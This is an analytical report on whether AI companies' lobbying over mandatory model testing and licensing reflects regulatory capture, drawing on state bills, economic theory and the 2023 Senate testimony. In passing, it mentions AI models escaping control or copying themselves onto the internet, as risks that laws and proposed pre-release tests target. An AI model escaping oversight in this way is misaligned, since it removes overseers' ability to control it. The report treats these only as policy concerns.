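# What AI companies' lobbying on mandatory testing shows about regulatory capture

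## The companies, the kinds of testing rule and the ways firms lobby

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have debated whether to require AI companies to test their most powerful models for severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and who should do the testing. The companies have lobbied on most of the major proposals. Unusually for an industry, several have also publicly asked for more regulation of their own products.

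One explanation for those requests is that the leading AI companies seek testing rules out of self-interest, to keep rivals out. A company with large revenues can pay for auditors, lawyers and security staff, but a start-up or a small group that gives its model away may not be able to. The safety case would then be a respectable reason for a barrier to entry. Critics of the AI companies call this regulatory capture, the term scholars use for rules or regulators that come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

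Critics from several political directions make the accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). From the left, Noah faulted President Trump for rejecting regulation but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, called the leading labs a cartel (Cohere, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*). Even Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned of an oligopoly (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Market Control?*).

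Anthropic rejects the charge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks with a long statement against "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions, and Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys", as Fortune (2025) reported. Both readings still had support in December 2026. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted two journalists who took the companies' pleas for regulation as an admission that they did not trust themselves or each other in an open race. It added that the companies might just want to block new competitors.

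Most of these speakers have a stake in the debate. Gomez sells models in competition with the companies he accuses, and Hoffman's firm has invested in the one he defends. Their statements about motive are therefore weak evidence. A company's requests to a legislature considering a specific testing rule are better evidence, but interpreting them requires some knowledge of the companies, the rules and how firms lobby.

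### The companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models. Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds the Gemini models, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earn most of theirs from advertising. Microsoft sells software and computing power, offers OpenAI's models to its customers and trains its own models. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes the chatbot Grok. All six companies train, or aim to train, the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that do so are called frontier developers, though each law defines the category differently.

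The most important difference for regulation is between closed and open-weight models. A company that sells access to a closed model keeps it on servers the company controls, so it can add safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model after a bad test result. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to run or modify, and can't recall them afterward. A rule that holds developers responsible for later versions of a model, or requires them to be able to shut it down, is an expense for a closed developer and close to a prohibition for an open one. Meta built much of its standing in AI by publishing the weights of its Llama models, so it had more to fear from such rules than Anthropic did.

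The division is imprecise. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, circulated an open letter in support of open-weight models. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reported that Meta and Microsoft were among the first signatories and that OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic was the one major exception. OpenAI and Google sell their strongest models as closed products, so a company's signature is weak evidence of how it does business.

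The effect of a testing rule also depends on a firm's size and range of businesses. A month's delay to a release costs Google or Meta a small part of its income, and OpenAI or Anthropic a much larger part. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a certification process would require. Microsoft and Google are also exposed because they rent computing power to other developers, and some proposals have put duties on data centre operators.

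### The ladder of testing duties

"Testing" covers very different duties, which can be roughly ranked by how much of the judgement about danger they take away from the developer.

The least demanding kind of rule has the developer write and publish a safety framework and test its own models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* of 2026 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as a model helping with weapons or escaping control. Under a self-testing rule, a developer about to release a new model would choose its own threshold for, say, dangerous biological knowledge, run its own tests, decide on safeguards and publish a summary of the results by the time of release. No outsider has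 to examine the model. The Californian and New York laws of 2025 go no further than this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that both laws leave outside assessment optional and require developers only to disclose whether they used it.

The next step is a compliance audit, an outside check on whether the developer followed its own framework and its legal duties. From January 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year and give it access to their unredacted documents. The auditor must provide a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", where it departed from the rules and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits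 as confirming compliance with the companies' "own standards". The audits can hold companies to those standards, but they don't assess whether the standards are strict enough.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders test the model itself, whatever the framework says. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, contains both duties, which makes them easy to compare. It is not law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the evaluation duty in July, that the House version has no such provision, and that negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by early December.

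| | Compliance audit | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer do what its framework and the law require? | How great is each type of catastrophic risk from the models, and is the developer's own risk report sound? |
| Frequency | Once a year | Within 30 days of each risk report, and at least every 120 days |
| Access | Documents, including unredacted versions | The same documents, the most capable models, and answers to the evaluator's questions |
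| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | The evaluator publishes its own report, with limited redactions |

Suppose a company's framework allows release if a model fails most of 200 questions about handling pathogens. An auditor checks that staff ran the test, recorded the score honestly and obeyed the rule. An evaluator might decide that the questions cover the wrong steps, write new ones and find that the model gives a novice serious help. The company would then have complied fully with its framework even though the model is dangerous. A company can also skip its own procedures and still have a harmless model. A company can therefore say truthfully that it supports "independent third-party audits" while it opposes outside testing of its models, and much of the lobbying in 2026 depends on the difference between the two.

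Audits and evaluations share a weakness because the company being examined usually pays for them. Gomez compares them to bond ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official standing to three rating firms, whose income came from the issuers they graded; by his account there were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. The Massachusetts text would go further by having the attorney general publish standards for evaluators, help new ones start up and, if the legislature provides the money, arrange public or pooled funding.

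Pre-release government evaluation is stricter still. In the United States, developers give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, access to unreleased models. Government staff then assess the models' capabilities and what they mean for national security. By June 2026, according to CSIS, CAISI had such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not on that list. The agreements are voluntary, so the company still decides whether to release a model. A rule that let the government block a release would be far stricter. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026), by Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, reports that Anthropic has proposed an agency with that power, while OpenAI wants CAISI built up as the central tester but does not address whether it could halt a release.

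The strictest kind of rule is licensing, under which a developer may not build or release a model without official permission. Microsoft's 2023 policy paper, as Pielemeier and colleagues summarise it, proposed a new regulator that would license both the data centres where models are trained and the models themselves before deployment. A licence differs from a power to block mainly in that, if the agency does nothing, the developer can't release the model.

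Some rules only look like licences. From January 2027, Illinois forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. This is closer to registration, because the developer has to supply information about itself, not proof that the model is safe.

### How companies make their positions known

In many US legislatures an organisation can register a position on a bill, such as "support", "oppose" or "oppose unless amended". A registered position is good evidence because it is tied to a named organisation and a particular bill. But it soon goes out of date, because bills change every few weeks and a company that opposed the May text may accept the August one. A missing position means little, since a company can choose not to register and let others oppose the bill.

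Letters provide more information, because they give reasons and usually make a specific request. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote to the Massachusetts negotiators that the state should copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a newsletter item that relays reporting by The Information. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, presented the company's stance as a warning about confusion. The request is more informative than the warning, because copying Illinois would mean requiring a compliance audit but no independent evaluation. Letters can also reveal a position that a tally misses. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, lists OpenAI as having no public stance on California's SB 53, but the same list cites a letter in which OpenAI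 urged the state's governor to align with federal and global rules instead of adding state requirements. Because letters are advocacy, they are much better evidence of what a company wants than of why it wants it.

A company's requests for amendments often matter more than whether it supports or opposes the whole bill. The public can usually compare two versions of a bill to see what was removed, but not who asked for the change. CSIS records that legislators added a third-party duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version, and that a similar duty was dropped from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Neither deletion can be attributed to a particular company without a letter, a meeting record or a legislator's account that connects the two. Press reports can also leave unclear who asked. Capitol News Illinois wrote that lawmakers sought a "de facto" national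 standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists", a phrase that doesn't identify the firms involved.

The lobbying record most often misleads when a trade association's position is attributed to its members. Groups such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association lobby for many technology companies at once. The Future of Life Institute lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google, and says that Meta opposed the RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups". An association's position is weak evidence of a member's, because companies also join for its work on issues such as taxes, privacy and trade, and its staff may take a position on an AI bill that some members dislike and others have never discussed. Members also disagree with each other. Anthropic took the opposite side from Google and OpenAI on the Massachusetts evaluation duty, according to Shopifreaks, and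 PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* carried a similar account. Any position taken by an association representing all three would have misrepresented at least one of them. A member may still be behind an association's opposition, because a company that wants to defeat a bill without opposing it publicly can let the association oppose it instead. An association's letter becomes evidence about a member when something else ties that member to it, such as a parallel letter or a seat on the committee that drafted it.

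Spending is better documented but harder to interpret. Federal lobbying reports give a company's total spending each quarter and the bills its lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took. Campaign finance filings name the donors to political committees, but those committees back candidates for several reasons at once, and an executive's donation is not the company's. Some nonprofit groups don't have to name their donors at all. Spending can show that a subject mattered to a firm. To learn which side the firm took, one has to look at the letters or at the candidates the money helped and hurt.

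A leaked draft of a bill that a company circulated in private can show, clause by clause, what the company wants when it is not writing for the public. But the draft may be an opening bid or one of several versions, and whoever leaks it has usually chosen when to do so. Public essays by chief executives are authentic and easy to find, but executives risk little by writing them because no legislature votes on an essay. When an essay conflicts with a letter about an actual bill, the letter deserves more weight.

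### The episodes in order

- 2023: calls for licences in the United States
- 2024: California's SB 1047
- 2025 and 2026: the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code by which providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act
- 2025: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act
- 2025 and 2026: attempts at preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one, and the campaign money around them
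- 2026: audit and evaluation bills in Illinois, Massachusetts and California
- 2026: the companies' own proposals for federal law

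## What the capture story and its competitors predict

A company's stance on a testing bill supports the capture story only if other explanations predict a different stance. People who look for a motive after reading the record will nearly always find one, so the predictions have to come first. They draw on work in economics and political science that is much older than the AI industry and doesn't all reach the same conclusions.

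### Regulation that an industry acquires

The economist George Stigler gave the capture story its classic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Scholars now treat the article as the founding text on regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used that phrase in it.

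Stigler asked why American oil refiners had obtained import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, instead of asking the government for cash. He answered that they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and he pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

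Stigler's main test concerned trucks, which began to take freight from the railroads in the 1920s. By the early 1930s every state limited their weight, officially to protect the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where rail hauls were longer, which made trucks less of a threat. He also found looser limits where the highways were better, as one would expect if the limits protected the roads as well as the railroads.

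Stigler added that small firms often get favourable terms because they have more influence in politics than in the market, a qualification that critics of the AI companies seldom mention. Under the oil programme, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Legislators therefore have their own reasons to spare small companies, so an exemption for start-ups in an AI bill is weak evidence of what the large developers wanted.

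### When a costly rule is profitable

A company would not normally ask for an expense. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed when it might. In their model one dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals produce until another unit would cost them more than it sells for. If a rule raises the rivals' costs, they produce less, the price rises and the dominant firm sells at the higher price. Its own costs may rise too. If demand for the product stays the same, the dominant firm gains whenever

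ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − s) × η))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in what an extra unit costs the rivals. The dominant firm's market share is s, while ε and η measure how strongly buyers and rival producers respond to price. The right-hand side is the price rise the rule makes possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the dominant firm has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. A rule that adds $9 to the rivals' cost per unit then raises the price by $4, and the dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than $4. If the firm had 90% of the market, the same rule would raise the price by only $1.50, because rivals would supply so little of the market.

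Put more simply, the condition for entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain strict rules because the rules hurt rivals more, is:

extra profit from weakened rivals > own cost of compliance

Testing rules fit the model imperfectly. Early work on raising rivals' costs dealt mainly with variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals’ fixed costs*. An auditor's fee is mostly a fixed cost, which does not grow with each customer served. A fixed cost raises the price only once a rival leaves the market or decides not to enter.

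Suppose a large firm backs a testing rule that costs every developer $10 million a year. A rival with $200 million in annual profit pays and competes as before, so the large firm gains nothing for its $10 million. A rival with $6 million in profit shuts down, but the large firm comes out ahead only if it earns more than $10 million from the exit of a company that was making $6 million. That is plausible only if the rule removes many such companies, or one that would have grown. If the rule exempts the small rival, the large firm again gains nothing. Open-weight developers are a separate case because they cannot meet some duties, whatever their size.

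### Bootleggers, Baptists and useful rules

Firms rarely win such rules alone. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes the coalitions that help them. The title refers to laws restricting the sale of alcohol. In the Independent Institute's retelling, Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because the laws raised their income. Yandle wrote that industry and labour want regulators to protect them "from competition, from technological change, and from losses", in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025). He argued that a carefully built regulation could do this while citizens believed it served only the public interest.

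In the AI version, researchers and campaigners who fear catastrophe are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers. The comparison explains how a self-interested firm could benefit from other people's sincerity, but it can't show that a given company is a bootlegger. The same company or executive might be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

A bootlegger's support doesn't make a law bad, either. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's reassessment of Stigler. Peltzman observed that even worthwhile safety rules can favour large firms. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. If an AI testing law burdened small developers, that would be a real drawback,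 but poor evidence of why anyone had supported the law.

### Corrosive capture and the burden of proof

Stigler's story concerns industries that obtain regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argued that the more common complaint in recent decades had been about industries that weaken it. They called this corrosive capture, in which organised firms make rules, or their enforcement, less strict than the public interest requires. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter judged that industry pressure to shrink regulation was probably considerably more common than pressure to expand it.

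They expected this because almost every firm benefits when costs fall, so an industry can unite behind deregulation, whereas an entry barrier hurts some members and divides the industry. This reasoning applies only partly to the AI industry, because a handful of very large developers could agree among themselves without consulting anyone else.

Carpenter and Moss also thought that scholars diagnosed capture far too easily. Stigler had advised scholars to deduce a law's purpose from its effects, but nearly every law benefits somebody, so a search for winners will almost always find some. Carpenter and Moss asked for evidence of three things: an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They did not consider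 a motive sufficient evidence of capture.

Carpenter and Moss doubted that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the usual textbook case, fully met this demanding standard, and they accepted that it might miss some real capture. The first requirement is the hardest to meet for AI testing, because people who disagree about how dangerous the models are will disagree about which law serves the public. Letters and registered positions are mostly evidence about the third requirement. Lobbying Congress for preemption is also harder to classify as capture, because Carpenter and Moss thought deregulation less likely to count when elected legislators enact it than when an agency does it quietly.

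They also distinguished degrees of capture. Under weak capture, an industry has reduced the value of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. A testing law could therefore be worth keeping even if an AI company had changed it in its own favour.

### Five accounts of a company's position

Policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggested several motives for AI companies' support of regulation, including a wish "to look good", a wish to keep the regulatory burden low and a real commitment to public safety. One, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. That suggestion combines two motives, fitting the law to current practice and burdening rivals, which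 lead to different behaviour once a bill requires more than these companies already do.

The table gives what one would expect from a large developer with a single motive. Real companies have several at once.

| Account | Stringency | Coverage threshold | Preemption | Liability | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of rivals | Backs strict rules that it can meet and rivals can't | Wants it low enough to catch rivals | Backs it only if the federal rule burdens rivals at least as much | Backs liability that falls hardest on rivals, for instance for modified open-weight models | Those under the rule oppose it, against the large firm |
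| Avoidance of cost | Opposes strict rules, accepts mild ones to head off worse | Wants it high enough to escape | Backs it, with a weak federal rule or none | Opposes it or asks for exemptions | Oppose the rule alongside the large firm, unless exempt |
| Fitting rules to existing practice | Backs what it already does, opposes anything further | Wants it to catch competitors that do less | Backs a single rule that matches its practice | Wants compliance with its own framework to count as a defence | Object if the rule demands practices they lack |
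| Sincere concern about risk | Backs strict rules, including ones that cost it dearly | Wants it to follow danger, whatever the firm's size | Backs it only if the federal rule protects the public as well | Accepts it for severe harm | No firm prediction |
| Reputation | Praises popular rules, resists costly ones out of sight | Wants a visible exemption for start-ups | Avoids the subject or leaves it to trade associations | Avoids open opposition | No firm prediction |

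Strict bills separate these accounts best. A company that wants to exclude rivals should support a duty that it can afford and they can't, while a company that wants to save money should oppose it. Sincere concern is harder to tell apart from exclusion because both predict support. Only sincere concern, though, predicts support for a rule that would burden the company heavily without hurting any competitor, such as a law that lets an agency block the company's releases but exempts all smaller companies. A sincere company might still oppose a strict bill that it considered badly designed, and then the amendments it requests are better evidence of its motives than its opposition.

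A revenue threshold shows less about regulatory capture than the companies and their critics suppose. Anthropic answers the capture charge by saying that its proposals apply only to firms earning more than $500 million a year, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. That addresses the concern about start-ups, but a rule could still hurt a large competitor with a different business model.

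The behaviour of smaller firms helps test the exclusion explanation, provided that the bill covers them. It would fit exclusion if large and small developers took opposite sides on a strict bill, and cost avoidance if they campaigned against it together. But small firms also have their own interests, and Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some capture accusations by companies that seemed to benefit from making them.

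Support for a mild rule is much less informative. If a rule requires a company to publish a safety framework it already publishes, complying costs almost nothing and supporting the rule brings good publicity. A company that is sincere about safety would support the rule as a modest improvement, and one that wants to hurt its rivals would support it because it slightly burdens any that have no framework. Only a company that rejects all regulation on principle would clearly be expected to oppose it.

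Even a company that cares only about cost may prefer a mild rule to none. In the best-known historical example, which Carpenter and Moss retell, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president in 1892 not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it could shield the railroads from harsher laws. Generations of scholars cited the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one interested observer predicted.

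Firms may also change their position on a rule because they already comply with it. Large US cotton mills stopped asking for changes to a workplace dust standard once they had paid to comply. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss replied that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

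The word "capture" causes the most trouble when it covers both entry-barrier and corrosive capture at once. A critic can then call a company's support for a strict bill entry-barrier capture, its opposition corrosive capture, and its silence capture through a trade association. Each diagnosis may be correct in a given case, but a company's stance is not evidence for a theory that fits every possible stance. Critics who say that safety rules are a plot against rivals are alleging entry-barrier capture, and a company's opposition to strict rules is evidence against that claim, even if the same opposition supports a charge of corrosive capture. A company could pursue both aims by asking for strict duties on others and lenient ones on itself, but to show that, a critic would need to identify the clauses that produce the difference.

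### How far a single position should shift opinion

A small calculation shows how unequal the evidence from strict and mild bills can be. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that 50 of 100 AI companies want to exclude rivals and the other 50 want to avoid costs. Suppose also that each company in the first group has a 20% chance of opposing a strict testing bill, and each company in the second has an 80% chance. We would then expect 50 companies to oppose the bill, 10 from the first group and 40 from the second. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely, and then saw a company oppose the bill, should put the probability that it wants to exclude rivals at 20%.

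The companies then consider a mild bill, which excluders support with probability 0.7 and cost-avoiders with probability 0.6. Of the 50 companies that opposed the strict bill, seven excluders and 24 cost-avoiders support the mild one. The share of excluders rises to 7 in 31, or about 23%, so support for the mild bill offsets little of the effect of opposition to the strict one.

The result depends heavily on the bill. If the strict bill would have cost the company more than it could gain from weaker rivals, even a company trying to exclude rivals would probably oppose it. If the probability of such a company opposing the bill is 0.6 instead of 0.2, its opposition lowers the probability of exclusion only from 50% to 43%. We therefore have to check whether the bill would have given the company an advantage before treating its opposition as evidence against the capture story.

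The calculation also leaves out the other accounts. If we add 50 companies that want the law to match what they already do, and they also oppose the strict bill with probability 0.8, then a company's opposition lowers the probability of exclusion from one in three to 11%. But cost avoidance and existing practice are tied at 44% each, so evidence against exclusion does not show which alternative is right.

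A company usually settles its policy once, and the same staff then apply it from state to state, so after the first opposition letter we should expect the next whatever the motive. If the chance of a second letter is 0.95 under both accounts, the probability of exclusion stays at 20%. Counting each of five letters as fresh evidence at the original probabilities would wrongly cut it to about one in a thousand.

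The same problem arises with any data from repeat participants. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied comments sent to US federal agencies. Many organisations had commented several times, so the paper's statistical models gave each organisation its own baseline. Positions that several companies take through one trade association overlap similarly. A later position adds more evidence when something relevant has changed, for example when a new bill would hurt the company and spare its rivals, or when a company that used to publish its model weights stops doing so.

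### Empirical studies of AI lobbying

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists working on those subjects in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. Because many lobbyists have several clients, they also counted each lobbyist-client pair, and companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Since the disclosures don't record which side a lobbyist took, these figures can't distinguish exclusion from cost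 avoidance.

Wei and colleagues looked more directly at what companies want. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and others, mostly in the United States, and promised them anonymity. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer asked which outcomes might amount to capture, showed each expert a table of ways industry can exert influence, and asked which of those ways mattered most in AI policy.

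| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Selective release or withholding of information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that companies were building barriers to entry. One said developers did not yet have a commercial success worth protecting, which is no longer true. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had already captured US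 policy on general-purpose AI.

The study therefore favours the corrosive form over the entry-barrier form, but it records only expert opinion in early 2024, before the companies had faced a vote on a binding state testing bill. The researchers found some interviewees through people they knew, so the 17 may have shared sources as well as views. Wei and colleagues also reported that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private, which bears on the reputation account.

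Birhane, Angius and colleagues later drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters (*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, 2026). They counted 249 instances. The most common argument against oversight was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%.

Those arguments belong to corrosive capture, but the counts are weak evidence that it predominates. A company that wanted strict rules to hurt rivals would talk about safety, so it would not be counted in a tally of anti-regulation arguments. The counts also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people read each article, and before discussion they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms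 for only 21 of the 100. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs. Many items on their list, such as private meetings or sponsorship of events, would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard without evidence that they changed policy.

Another worry is that policymakers who know little about AI turn to the companies that build it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that those companies are not disinterested. Scholars call it "information capture" when firms gain control over a regulator through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI.

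They found little. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, which suggested to the researchers that firms leave the formal argument to their associations. The study did not record which policies the commenters favoured, so it doesn't show whether companies asked for stricter or weaker rules. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, including private meetings and testimony to Congress. And an agency can cite a comment without changing its rule. Tran and colleagues point to earlier research on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

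## 2023: calls for licences and the first accusations of capture

The US Congress had no testing bill close to a vote in 2023, so a company could propose rules without much risk of having to obey them soon. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing, the strictest kind of rule. In the European Union, where a binding law was well advanced, the same two companies had been asking for lighter requirements.

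### A licensing agency for future models

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent audits. The auditors would check whether the model itself met safety thresholds, which is closer to independent evaluation than to a compliance audit.

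Altman suggested two ways to decide which models needed a licence. The easier was a threshold for the computing power used in training. He preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects whose models didn't need a licence could work under a different framework, but "we still need them to comply with things," he said, because a smaller model could also do great harm.

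He described the entry barrier himself when asked about the perils of a new agency. He said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that a burden which "a company like us could handle" might crush a smaller one. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor testifying beside him, added the term "regulatory capture" as a warning about the agency's design, though he supported creating the agency.

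The exemption weakens the case for capture, because a large firm gains little from a rule that spares its small rivals. It doesn't rule capture out, because a threshold can still stop a small company from growing into a large one, and an open-weight developer could hardly accept a licence that an agency might revoke after the weights were released. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few developers at the frontier brought "benefits and danger", one benefit being that the government would have fewer companies to watch.

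Altman's proposal would not have required OpenAI to get a licence for GPT-4, the model it was then selling. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human abilities across the board, not for what models could do at the time. He thought reaching that point might take a long time.

The testimony immediately helped OpenAI's reputation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which argued that the licensing plan was not ready. A company would have given this testimony whether it feared its own technology, wanted good publicity or wanted a barrier against rivals.

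Not all large companies wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence, but she still thought existing regulators could handle most of the regulation.

### Microsoft and the licensed data centre

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft's *Governing AI* endorsed Altman's call and added much of the detail. The endorsement was hardly independent, because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built the supercomputer OpenAI used to train its models.

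Under Microsoft's plan, a developer of a highly capable model would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test it before release. The developer could run the model only in a licensed data centre. The data centre's operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design to get the licence. It might also have to identify customers in sensitive cases and report unusually large uses of computing power.

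Of the requests made in 2023, Microsoft's proposal to license data centres could most plausibly have raised rivals' costs. Developers would have been allowed to buy only from approved sellers, and Microsoft, which rents out data centres, could expect to be one of them. A company with many data centres can also spread the fixed cost of a licence more thinly than a company with one. Microsoft tried to meet the objection by writing that developers should have several vendors to choose from and could qualify to run their own centres. The plan would also have burdened Microsoft, both as a developer and as a data-centre operator. Without a fee schedule or a list of standards, nobody could work out whether Microsoft stood to gain.

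In September Microsoft backed a more definite proposal, a framework for legislation that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had published. It included a licensing regime, an independent oversight body, audits and testing before release. Microsoft's president told the senators in his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), that "Microsoft supports this approach". He also favoured replacing Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, with something better suited to AI.

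The companies therefore offered more than vague goodwill. Smith endorsed licensing in a named proposal by two senators who had the standing to pursue it. But the proposal was an outline, with no threshold or deadline for him to accept or refuse, and he left open "a large variety of hugely important details", including the effect on open-source models. His endorsement is stronger evidence of support than Altman's answers at a hearing, but much weaker than a letter in favour of a finished bill would be.

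Google did not join the call. In a white paper from the same month, quoted in *Governing AI*, it advised governments to have existing regulators in each sector update their rules to cover AI, which is closer to IBM's position than to OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

European officials began drafting the AI Act before ChatGPT existed. The European Commission's original proposal did not cover general-purpose systems (Fortune, 2023). At the end of 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, published a version that covered them where they might be put to high-risk uses. A "high-risk" label brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

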